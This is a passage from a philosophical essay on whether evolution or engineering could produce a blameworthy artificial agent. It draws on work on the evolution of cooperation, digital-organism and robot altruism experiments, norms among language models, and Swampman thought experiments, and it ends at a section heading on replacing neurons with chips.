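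Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, argues in *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) that natural selection would favour such animals because no organism can come prepared for every situation it might meet. Some organisms instead work as feedback control systems, which pursue a goal, decide how best to pursue it in the current situation, and monitor whether the action is working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he adds that the species on the line to humans had distinct decision-making architectures, each more complex than the last, and he thinks people who want more human-like AI could learn from them.

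Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) treats free will as a capacity of this kind. According to List, Dennett argued that creatures that can decide flexibly do better in complex environments, so it would not be surprising if free will had evolved. Dennett also denied that determinism makes everything inevitable. An animal that sees a branch falling and steps aside has avoided the branch, even if earlier causes determined that it would. Mitchell rejects determinism, and thinks that physics at the smallest scale leaves outcomes partly open, so that the organisation of the whole animal can settle them. The disagreement matters little for premise 3, since on both views selection produced the capacity without a plan.

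Neither account explains blameworthiness. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, has alternatives and adjusts its approach as the bird moves, yet it is exempt from blame. It has something like reactivity but no receptivity to moral reasons, so it does not recognise the bird's suffering as a reason to stop.

### Partners, then groups

Tomasello argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that receptivity to moral reasons grew out of needing other people. He describes two steps. By about 400,000 years ago, early humans had begun to hunt in pairs for food that neither could get alone. Each partner had to understand their shared goal and the other's role, and each depended on the other to keep going. About 150,000 years ago, people began to live in larger groups with their own cultures, where they had to cooperate with members they hardly knew. Expectations between partners then became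 norms for everyone in the group.

Suppose that one of two early hunters grabs most of the meat. Tomasello thinks the other would have protested, perhaps only with a squawk. The protest informs the greedy partner of the other's resentment and presupposes that she knows better, but it is not yet a punishment. She can put things right or risk losing a partner she depends on for her next meal. If Tomasello is right, this is a recognisable precursor of accountability, because one agent makes a demand of another and expects her to see it as a reason to act.

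The greedy hunter may give the meat back only because she is afraid of going hungry. In that case she is receptive to prudential reasons, as many animals are. Tomasello has to show that people came to treat a partner as having a claim. Fossils are unlikely to settle this, so he and his colleagues have compared young children with living apes.

In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken, Chen and Tomasello compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees. Each child and chimpanzee took part in four activities with an adult human, some of them practical problems and some games. At a set point in each activity, the adult stopped. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin by communicating with him, and no chimpanzee did. The children seem to have thought of the activity as something they and the adult were doing together.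 But three chimpanzees is a tiny sample, and their partner belonged to another species, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

A later experiment is closer to the case of the meat. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), arranged for one of two three-year-olds to end up with three rewards and the other with one. The child with three equalised the rewards much more often when the two had worked together for them than when they had worked side by side or had simply found them. Collaborating did not change how often chimpanzees let a partner have food. General kindness doesn't easily explain the children's behaviour, because a kind child would also have shared rewards that were simply found. Working together seems to have given the other child a claim to an equal share.

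The result fits Tomasello's first step but cannot confirm his dates, because chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and three-year-olds today have spent their lives among adults who tell them to share. Three-year-olds are also not yet blameworthy. On Tomasello's account of development, children begin to protest against broken joint commitments at about three and become responsible agents at about six or seven. Tomasello (2024) argues in *Agency and Cognitive Development* that learning alone cannot explain this timetable, because if it could, children would be able to learn anything at any age. He thinks they are also growing into a cognitive architecture that evolved for making decisions, including shared ones.

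If so, evolution produced a creature that becomes responsible when other people raise it. Someone who assembled an adult human brain would have to reproduce the effects of that upbringing as well as the anatomy.

### How people came to blame one another

Fischborn's *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility* builds on Tomasello's two steps to explain the habit of judging others blameworthy, as distinct from the capacity to be blameworthy. Fischborn defines a judgement of moral responsibility as a conviction that some response to a person, such as punishment or praise, would be justified, and he distinguishes two senses of "justified". In the demand sense, the response is called for, as when people complain that a thief has got away with it. In the permission sense, the response is permissible, which is what people doubt when they worry about punishing an innocent person.

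Fischborn thinks both senses began with thieves from outside the hunt. A squawk may be enough to remind a greedy partner of her tacit agreement, but a stranger who turns up after the kill has agreed to nothing and may fight. Hunters who felt moved to drive such strangers off would have kept more of their food, and this motivation was the earliest form of the demand sense. But each hunter would do even better if the other took the risk of driving the stranger off alone, which economists call a second-order free-rider problem. The permission sense helped to solve this problem, because a hunter who could tell that his partner was also ready to act could attack with him, which was safer for both.

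In larger groups, people could gossip to find out whether others would support them. Fischborn retells an episode Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti, net hunters in central Africa. A man called Cephu quietly moved his net so that the animals the others were driving would run into it first. The group walked home in a bad temper and said little until another man declared that Cephu was an animal and they should treat him like one. Everybody then joined in, complaining about his separate camp, his dirtiness and how he treated his relatives. Cephu apologised and had to give back the meat.

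The philosopher Matteo Mameli proposed a different solution, in which people evolved to be angry at anyone who fails to be angry at wrongdoers. Fischborn objects that this is not what it means to think a wrongdoer deserves blame, because that judgement is about the wrongdoer, not bystanders. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who surveyed group punishment in fifty foraging societies and found no mention of anyone punishing those who had declined to punish.

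Fischborn admits that his account is speculative and no more plausible than the theories it rests on. He also does not explain how people came to care about a wrongdoer's intentions, though he thinks this is unlikely to have happened before the second step. On his account, the earliest judgements ignored what the offender had meant to do, so the people making them would not have distinguished Abegail from Babila.

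Even if all of this is true, it does not show that anyone is blameworthy. On Fischborn's account, people evolved to blame because blaming let them deal with free riders at less risk, and it would have been just as useful if no free rider had ever deserved blame. He uses the account to explain why the belief in responsibility is so hard to weaken. In one experiment he cites, researchers weakened people's belief in free will, but the participants blamed a thief as much as before. He also suggests that bad acts were the more pressing problem for our ancestors, which would explain why people today call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. The fact that people everywhere blame one another therefore gives little support to premise 1.

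The account doesn't refute premise 1 either. Eyesight evolved because it was useful, but seeing a leopard is useful mainly when there is a leopard. Protest is similar in one respect, because it is useful only if its target can understand it and change course. If a tendency to protest evolved, some individuals must have responded to protests, which is some evidence that the capacities for control evolved alongside the practice of blaming. Driving off a thief doesn't provide the same evidence, because it works equally well on a hyena. Neither practice would have been more useful if wrongdoers deserved to suffer in the basic sense, so the account doesn't support premise 1 in that sense. A response-dependent theorist can find more support in Fischborn's account, but she still has to say when blame is fitting.

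### From one case to a possibility

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an actual instance. If premise 1 holds, human beings are an existence proof that processes with no aim can produce a blameworthy agent. If premise 2 also holds, those processes and the exercise of the capacities are physical.

The proof extends only to things that share the relevant features of its example. Every blameworthy human has living neurons, which may be one of those features, so premise 6 does not follow. To find out whether the material matters, we need cases in which someone changes the material and keeps everything else the same.

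It also doesn't follow that engineers could do what evolution did. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine a similar argument about human-level intelligence, from David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Chalmers's version, evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, then people can probably do it too, before long. The conclusion follows, but almost all of the difficulty is in defending the second premise. People usually accept it for one of two reasons. Some think that a problem solved by a blind process can't be very hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it too. Others think that engineers could run evolution again on computers, which Shulman and Bostrom estimate would take at least 10³¹ operations a second for a year if nobody found shortcuts.

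Evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Engineers can avoid this waste. But both points assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and it is surprisingly difficult to find out whether it did.

### A million planets

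If there were a million planets with life, creatures who can wonder about blame would evolve on half of them under the easy hypothesis and on exactly one under the hard hypothesis. A reader might begin by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

If a probe landed on one of the planets at random and found such creatures, you should become almost certain of the easy hypothesis. The chance of that finding is 1/2 if the easy hypothesis is true and 1/1,000,000 if the hard one is, so the odds shift from 1:1 to 500,000:1. But people on Earth looked at the planet they came from, and everyone who does that will find that evolution succeeded there. The chance of that finding is therefore 1 on either hypothesis, and the odds stay at 1:1.

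This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the way the observer got the evidence guaranteed what it would be. My reasoning above about the people on Earth follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Here the class is evolved creatures who can ask the question.

Other philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, on which the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with more observers like you. There are 500,000 inhabited planets on the easy hypothesis and one on the hard hypothesis. If the planets have equal populations, the odds move to 500,000:1 in favour of the easy hypothesis, as they would if a probe had landed. This rescues the evolutionary argument, but it also implies that we can learn a great deal about biology just from existing, which is hard to believe. In Shulman and Bostrom's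 example, the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should then bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely.

The biological evidence matters more to those who accept only the first assumption. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors had whatever intelligence requires, but not that anything else did, so a capacity that also appears outside our line is informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants are clever too, and their lines also separated from ours long ago.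 Evolving abilities like these from the worm can't have been extremely difficult, unless the worm had some rare advantage that all its descendants inherited. Shulman and Bostrom caution that eyes evolved many times, but always with the help of proteins and genes that the common ancestor already had.

This evidence does not extend to blameworthiness, because remembering and using tools are not what distinguish Babila from a cat. On Tomasello's account, the distinctive capacities are joint commitment and a grasp of norms, and his group's experiments suggest that even chimpanzees lack joint commitment. If he is right, these capacities have evolved only once as far as anyone knows, and the selection effect makes a single occurrence on our own line uninformative.

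The timing of evolution on Earth also gives evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another billion or so. A step in evolution is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. If intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, then among planets where it evolved in time, the chance that it arose within the first fraction f of the period is about fⁿ. For the Earth, f is roughly 0.8. With seven hard steps the chance is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and with twenty it is about 1%, so there were probably not very many hard steps. But the physicist Brandon Carter, who began this line of reasoning, also concluded that there was probably at least one, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would be odd that it took most of the available time here.

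On the same model, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Both of Tomasello's steps fall within that period, so if the model is right, at least one of them was not hard in this sense. This is the best reason in the evolutionary record to think that responsible agents are not a fluke once there are clever apes. But the model assumes that each step had a constant chance of occurring, which is a large simplification for anything that depends on culture. And a step that is hard for evolution may still be easy for engineers.

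### Learning from human data

Instead of copying evolution, engineers might train a system on records of what people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot work on any realistic timescale. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-like program is possible in principle, but they deny that this makes one feasible to build.

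They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method she likes. She can draw as many pairs as she wants from a distribution D, each pair consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for a situation drawn at random

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description that s needs. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. So Dr. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and she is allowed to fail most of the time.

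The proof is by contradiction, and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and must determine whether some small, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning roughly that the work required grows infeasibly fast as the inputs get longer. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could give it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, the solver would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve the puzzle efficiently, contradicting Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built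 in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but unlike a human mind in rigorous ones.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument uses the letter D in two senses. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including ones unrelated to people. The proof therefore rules out a method that can learn every such distribution, which a method for learning human behaviour might not need to do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and derive that no computer could learn to classify those photographs, although computers have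 been doing so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that the conditions make the task easier in some ways but may make it harder in another, because they require success on arbitrary data. Human conduct is highly structured, and a learning method can use that structure. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess.

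Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything is. People do long calculations with pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. He claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible, and does not claim to have shown that it is feasible.

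His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about minds. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with experience because its standard is low, and language models continue ordinary English sentences acceptably far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that errors multiply as situations become more complex. They may be right, but that is a prediction about particular systems and has to be tested on them.

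Even a repaired version of this theorem would do little to weaken the argument about blameworthiness. The argument's conclusion is only about what the laws of nature allow, and van Rooij and colleagues are willing to grant that much. Premise 4 also concerns making a system with a person's physical organisation, and nobody would do that by collecting samples of the person's behaviour.

### Birds and aeroplanes

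Moravec compared the evolution of intelligence to flight, in which birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" before people managed it. The comparison is good partly because seeing animals fly was of so little practical help. People had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Many inventors built flapping wings, but the design that worked had fixed wings for lift and a separate engine and propellers for thrust. George Cayley had sketched this separation of lift and thrust in 1799, but he had no engine to make it practical.

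In Cayley's time, every heavy thing that flew under its own power was alive, so observing birds could not show whether anything other than living tissue could fly. The discovery that lift depends on a wing's shape and how it moves through the air was evidence that other materials could work, because a canvas wing can have the right shape. A defender of premise 6 needs a similar discovery about control and awareness, because she has to know what these capacities depend on before she can say that a computer could have them.

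An aeroplane also flies without behaving much like a bird. It cannot perch on a branch, for example. Dr. Ingenia's task was to reproduce human behaviour, which is more like building a pigeon than building something that flies. Blameworthiness does not require human-like behaviour either. An alien might have tastes and habits that no human could predict, and still be blameworthy because it saw that it was hurting someone and carried on out of contempt.

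The comparison is less helpful for recognising success. Anyone could see that the Wrights' machine had left the ground, and that settled whether it was flying. A machine that apologised for stepping on your foot, however, might still be exempt from blame. Putting a police officer in the room would test the machine's control, as it would test Babila's, but there is no agreed test for whether the machine was aware that the foot coming down was its own.

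## Digital organisms and robots that evolved to cooperate

Evolution can happen without living cells. Daniel Dennett pointed out that it occurs wherever things replicate, vary and differ in fitness. Computer programs can do all three, and researchers have been breeding them since the 1990s. Their experiments keep the process of evolution but change the material, which is roughly the kind of case a defender of premise 6 needs. They also avoid the selection effect that makes human history so hard to interpret, because the experimenters did not descend from the programs and can therefore observe and count failures.

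### How Avida works

Avida is software for breeding digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how a complex ability can evolve from simpler ones.

Each population lived on a lattice with room for 3,600 organisms. An organism's genome was a loop of instructions, drawn from 26 types, that it executed in order. Some of the instructions copied the genome. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so it averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per copy. An offspring was placed in its parent's cell or a neighbouring one and replaced any organism already there, so programs that copied themselves faster tended to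 take over the population.

Executing instructions used up energy, and organisms could gain more by performing logical functions on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest of these was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. For 1100 and 1010, the correct output is 1001. The only logical operation among the instructions was "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, correctly arranged among other instructions. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

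The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced more genomes. No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

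In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, 18 of which were harmful. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU.

These results support the idea behind premise 3, that a process with no aim can produce a complex ability, and show that this can happen in a computer. They also suggest that receptivity to moral reasons will evolve in a computer only if the intermediate stages are useful in themselves. Tomasello's account of hunting partners is a guess about what those stages were in humans, and nobody knows what they would be for programs.

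The results give premise 6 only limited support. The 23 populations performed EQU in different ways, with between 17 and 43 essential instructions, so EQU is multiply realisable. But EQU is defined by its inputs and outputs, so anything that gives the right answers performs it. Control may be partly defined this way too, since we test for it by considering what the agent would have done if the reasons had been different, but awareness of one's own act may not be defined by inputs and outputs at all.

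### Organisms that give energy away

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) added instructions to Avida that let an organism donate energy to a neighbour. The donor lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50. One instruction gave to a neighbouring parent or offspring, another gave to a random neighbour, and a third did nothing and served as a control. The ancestor had none of these instructions. By the end of 50 trials, organisms were giving to kin nearly 100 times each, which was the most the researchers allowed. When the researchers removed the kin instruction, organisms gave to random neighbours less often than they executed the control instruction.

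The explanation is that relatives are likely to carry the same genes, so an instruction to give to kin often helps copies of itself, while an instruction to give to anybody also helps organisms that lack it. More accurate targeting worked even better. When Clune and colleagues added an instruction to give only to neighbours whose genomes were more than 85% identical to the giver's, organisms used it about 90 times each and used the kin instruction fewer than 10 times.

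Another instruction made an organism donate only to others that had used the same instruction some minimum number of times. Donations rose to about that minimum, whether it was 1 or 100, then leveled off. Selection had removed genomes that led organisms to give much more or less. The organisms did not calculate how much to give, though we would call a person calculating if he gave just enough to receive gifts from others.

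The researchers wrote all these instructions, including the check on who counted as kin. Evolution changed how often organisms used a ready-made form of giving.

### Hamilton's rule in groups of robots

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others at a cost to oneself will spread. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule says that this happens when

rb − c > 0.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and b is the number that those it helps can expect to gain. The relatedness r is roughly the probability that helper and recipient share a given gene by descent. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

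Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on small wheeled robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They put eight robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot that pushed an item to a white wall could either keep a reward worth c or give it up so that the seven others divided a reward worth b. Each robot had six sensors and a small neural network, and its 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. One of the network's three outputs determined whether the robot shared. They simulated the robots' physics because nobody could run hundreds of generations with real robots, but they had shown earlier that genomes evolved this way also work in real ones.

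They tested five levels of relatedness and five cost-to-benefit ratios, putting 20 populations through 500 generations of selection for each combination. To get a relatedness of about 0.75, they made groups with seven copies of one robot and one of another. Each of the seven had six copies of itself among its seven companions, and the eighth had none, so the average relatedness was (7 × 6/7 + 1 × 0)/8 = 0.75.

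Suppose a robot in such a group can either keep an item, which earns it 1 point, or share the item, which earns the others 4 points. Then rb − c = 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so sharing should spread. If relatedness is only 0.25 and keeping the item is worth 3 points, then rb − c = 0.25 × 4 − 3 = −2, and sharing should nearly disappear.

Waibel and colleagues found that in every combination, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour and the populations drifted.

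The robot experiment was a cleaner test than most natural cases because the benefit of sharing did not depend on how many others shared. Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure that adds an organism's effects on its relatives to its own fitness. Some recent papers propose abandoning it, and Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed problems rest on misunderstandings. Whichever side is right, the robots shared or kept their food as Hamilton's rule predicted.

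### Helping without moral reasons

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it helps others to reproduce at a cost to the helper's own reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that this definition concerns consequences, not intentions, so sterile worker ants count as altruists. The robots that shared food count too, but praise and blame depend on why someone helped or refused to help.

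We can ask whether a robot from an unrelated group that keeps all its food would have acted differently if the reasons had been different, as we asked of Babila. If the other robots had needed the food far more, the robot would have done the same thing, because its sensors detect only nearby objects and the colour of the walls and would have given the same readings. It is not receptive to the others' need, so it is exempt from blame. For the same reason, a robot that shares its food deserves no praise.

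Helping behaviour evolved in these experiments, but moral concepts, receptivity to moral reasons and awareness of wrongdoing did not. The organisms therefore do not qualify as moral agents even on undemanding views. Semler (2025), for example, argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent need not be conscious, but still requires it to have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. Waibel and colleagues stress that helping relatives does not require sophisticated cognition, which makes the evolution of helping both less surprising and weaker evidence that anything like a conscience would follow.

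### Norms among language models

Language models start with much more, because their training texts are full of promises, complaints and apologies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models interact in small groups, a whole population can settle on shared conventions, which a committed minority can later overturn. It also describes an experiment in which researchers varied how vengeful and how bold the agents were, and the agents developed metanorms through conversation. These norms require members to punish anyone who fails to punish a wrongdoer, a practice Boehm did not find among foragers.

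Whether these are really norms depends on the definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes one that does not presuppose human psychology. Under this definition, a regularity is a norm if the members of a group maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and if a similar group could have settled on a different one. If all the animals in a dry region drink at the same water hole, that isn't a norm, because the landscape explains it.

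Some pricing algorithms seem to fit the definition. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which learning algorithms kept their prices above the competitive level and punished price-cutters with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with the same settings, the algorithms arrived at many different prices. The definition requires each agent to have a stake in something, but acting as if it matters is enough. An algorithm can therefore start a price war without thinking that its rival did anything wrong, and a population can have norms and sanctions even if it would not be appropriate to blame any of its members.

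Anagnou and Salge object that current experiments either look for human-like psychology in the models or write the stakes into the agents' instructions. Such experiments can't show what stakes the models bring with them. The models also learned from people who already had norms, so norms among models do not show that moral capacities can arise afresh in another medium.

### Gudmunsen's proposal

Artificial organisms might evolve moral capacities of their own. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that this is the most promising way to make a moral agent. On his view, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and it isn't autonomous if its actions originate in its makers' actions. Avida's organisms aren't autonomous in this sense because researchers chose both the possible mutations and the rewards.

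Gudmunsen wants to replace those choices with two kinds of complexity. A complex environment would have shifting climates, land and sea, and room for both predators and grazers, so that no way of life stayed best for long. A complex physics, detailed down to something like cells, would let organisms evolve new organs instead of recombining items from a list. The designers would not intervene, and an automatic procedure would create even the first organisms and landscapes. Evolution would then be the main source of the organisms' conduct, as it is of ours.

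Gudmunsen expects moral capacities to appear in stages. Bees cooperate by instinct, chimpanzees can also represent one another's goals, and humans have moral concepts. He gives artificial organisms a high chance of reaching the chimpanzee stage and a lower but still significant chance of reaching the human one. Chimpanzees are exempt from blame, so moral responsibility depends on reaching the human stage. He grants that this has happened only once on Earth, and we can infer very little about how likely it is from a single case in our own lineage.

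Game theory does not prove that cooperation pays in every world with evolution, though he is confident about the earlier stages partly because he thinks it does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 points each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If a fraction p of the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, an altruist averages 11p and a selfish organism averages 20p + 5(1 − p) = 15p + 5. The selfish average is always higher, so the altruists die out.

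Simulated robots have behaved in the same way. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots with no memory of past encounters evolved to help their partners often if the partners were clones, but hardly helped at all in any of the ten populations with unrelated partners. Helping needs something like kinship, or repeated meetings between individuals who can recognise each other. Complex worlds would probably provide both, so a weaker version of Gudmunsen's claim is plausible. But cooperation doesn't seem to be enough for moral responsibility, since ants cooperate very well and nobody blames them for what they do.

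His proposal also assumes that artificial evolution can be open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new and more complex results indefinitely. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the score that most evolutionary programs use to choose survivors and relied on resource limits and competition instead. Evolution kept going in 7 of 12 runs, but in all seven the organisms' complexity levelled off. Letting organisms alter their surroundings with a lasting chemical made no difference to their complexity. These were small worlds, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

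Other researchers begin with language models. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives agents built on them a shared world and no set objectives. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that its agents adapted to a hostile environment and developed social behaviour. In the acknowledgements, its human authors thank seven agents by name for helping to shape the research, but take responsibility for the paper's claims themselves. Because such agents start with human concepts, they skip the hardest stage of Gudmunsen's route, but they also lack the independent history that the route was meant to provide.

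### Choosing a world

Even if designers intervene very little, someone has to decide which worlds to run. Sharma plans an experiment with 100 worlds in which the physics itself evolves, and worlds reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. Gudmunsen considers a designer who generates 10,000 environments and runs those most likely to produce brains. He worries that selecting worlds this way would reintroduce design and undermine the organisms' autonomy, so he recommends choosing them at random.

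That could take a great deal of computing power. If one world in 10,000 would produce a responsible organism, a designer choosing at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average, but nobody knows the real proportion. Gudmunsen mentions computing power as a practical challenge but does not estimate how much his worlds would need. The 2003 Avida experiments ran on 64 Pentium III processors. Shulman and Bostrom put the minimum for rerunning evolution once at 10³¹ operations a second for a year.

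The choice may not have to be random. Suppose that two designers run worlds in which exactly the same things happen. One chose its world because a forecast said it would produce brains, and the other drew its world's number from a hat. If an organism knowingly wrongs its neighbour in both worlds, it would be strange if it were to blame only in the world drawn from the hat. Gudmunsen could reply that the designer's purpose is part of the organism's history even if the organism never learns of it. But people who believe that God chose to create this world don't usually think that this excuses anyone in it.

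Selecting worlds where organisms are likely to think also differs from selecting worlds where they will do a particular thing the designer wants. The more specific the designer's aim, the harder it is to say that evolution is the source of the organisms' conduct.

In case moral concepts never evolve, Gudmunsen suggests adding them. Engineers could connect a language model to an organism at the chimpanzee stage, or extract the part of the organism that responds to moral reasons and install it as a kind of conscience in a machine that already uses language. Another program would translate real situations into the terms of the simulated world. He concedes that the resulting agent might not be fully autonomous. This is a serious concession, because the organism's history was supposed to make its conduct its own, but engineers would have chosen the new machine's parts and decided how to connect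 them. The translation would also have to preserve what matters morally, and a conscience that evolved to deal with the theft of simulated food might have no way to represent someone stepping on another person's foot.

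## Artificial copies of a responsible person

Engineers could try to copy a blameworthy agent instead of breeding one. Babila is a good candidate, since she knew that stepping on your foot would hurt, could have refrained, and did it anyway. Engineers might build a second Babila out of living cells, replace her neurons with electronic parts, or run her brain as a program on a computer. Each copy is further from biology than the one before. If a copy lacks a capacity that blameworthiness requires, we can ask which capacity it is and which change removed it.

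### A copy made of living cells

Suppose a laboratory builds an atom-by-atom copy of Babila as she was a minute before she reached you, and the copy walks over and stamps on your foot. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown state, but a very close match should be enough, since Babila's own state changes constantly without making her a different sort of person.

If mental capacities supervene on a person's current internal physical state, the copy has all of Babila's. It wants to hurt you, knows that it will, and would hold back if a police officer came in. It therefore meets the control and epistemic conditions just as Babila does. It is to blame for the stamp, but not for anything Babila did last week, even if it vividly seems to remember doing it.

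Token physicalism alone does not guarantee this, but the argument needs it to be true only under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that many philosophers think it is logically possible for a physical replica of a conscious being to lack experience, but don't deny that any such replica in the actual world would be conscious.

Davidson accepted supervenience, yet in 1987 he described a copy that has no thoughts. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. But Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone, and that he means nothing by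 the word "house", because he never learned it. This is consistent with supervenience if a thing's history is among the physical facts about it, just as where a dollar bill was printed is a physical fact about the bill.

Ruth Millikan reaches the same verdict for a different reason. She holds a teleological theory of mental content, on which the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she traces these functions to natural selection. Swampman's brain has no evolutionary history, so it has no function. If it would make good soup for a cannibal, she says, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she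 concludes that he doesn't think at all.

Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the main thing keeping the author's colleagues from accepting theories like Millikan's. Millikan replies that psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few because people share an evolutionary history. Swampman resembles us but doesn't share that history, so human psychology does not apply to him.

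Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees that Swampman can't serve as an example of a creature with mental representations, but uses him to test whether an agent's history matters to explaining its behaviour. We can test whether a can opener's colour matters by imagining it without the colour and asking whether it would still open cans. We can likewise imagine an agent without its history and ask whether our explanations still work. "It wanted to hurt you" explains why the copy of Babila stamped on your foot and predicts that it will aim again if you move. Both the explanation and the prediction are just as good after you learn that the copy came out of a tank this morning.

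If Davidson and Millikan are right, the copy lacks understanding. It might still have experiences, but it would have no intentions or beliefs, so the stamp would not be an intentional act and the copy would be exempt. But even on their theories, a laboratory copy has a stronger claim to understanding than Swampman, because its brain's arrangement comes from Babila's, which evolution and upbringing shaped. Millikan might insist on ordinary descent, but copying can preserve meaning, as it does when someone photocopies a recipe. Davidson did not deny that artificial things could think, and he said that Swampman only needed time to acquire a history. On his view, the copy would become blameworthy after living among people for a while.

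There is therefore a good case for the weak conclusion that somebody could make a blameworthy system, perhaps a living one. Designed agents raise the separate question of whether it would matter that a maker chose the system's character to serve a purpose.

### Replacing neurons with chips

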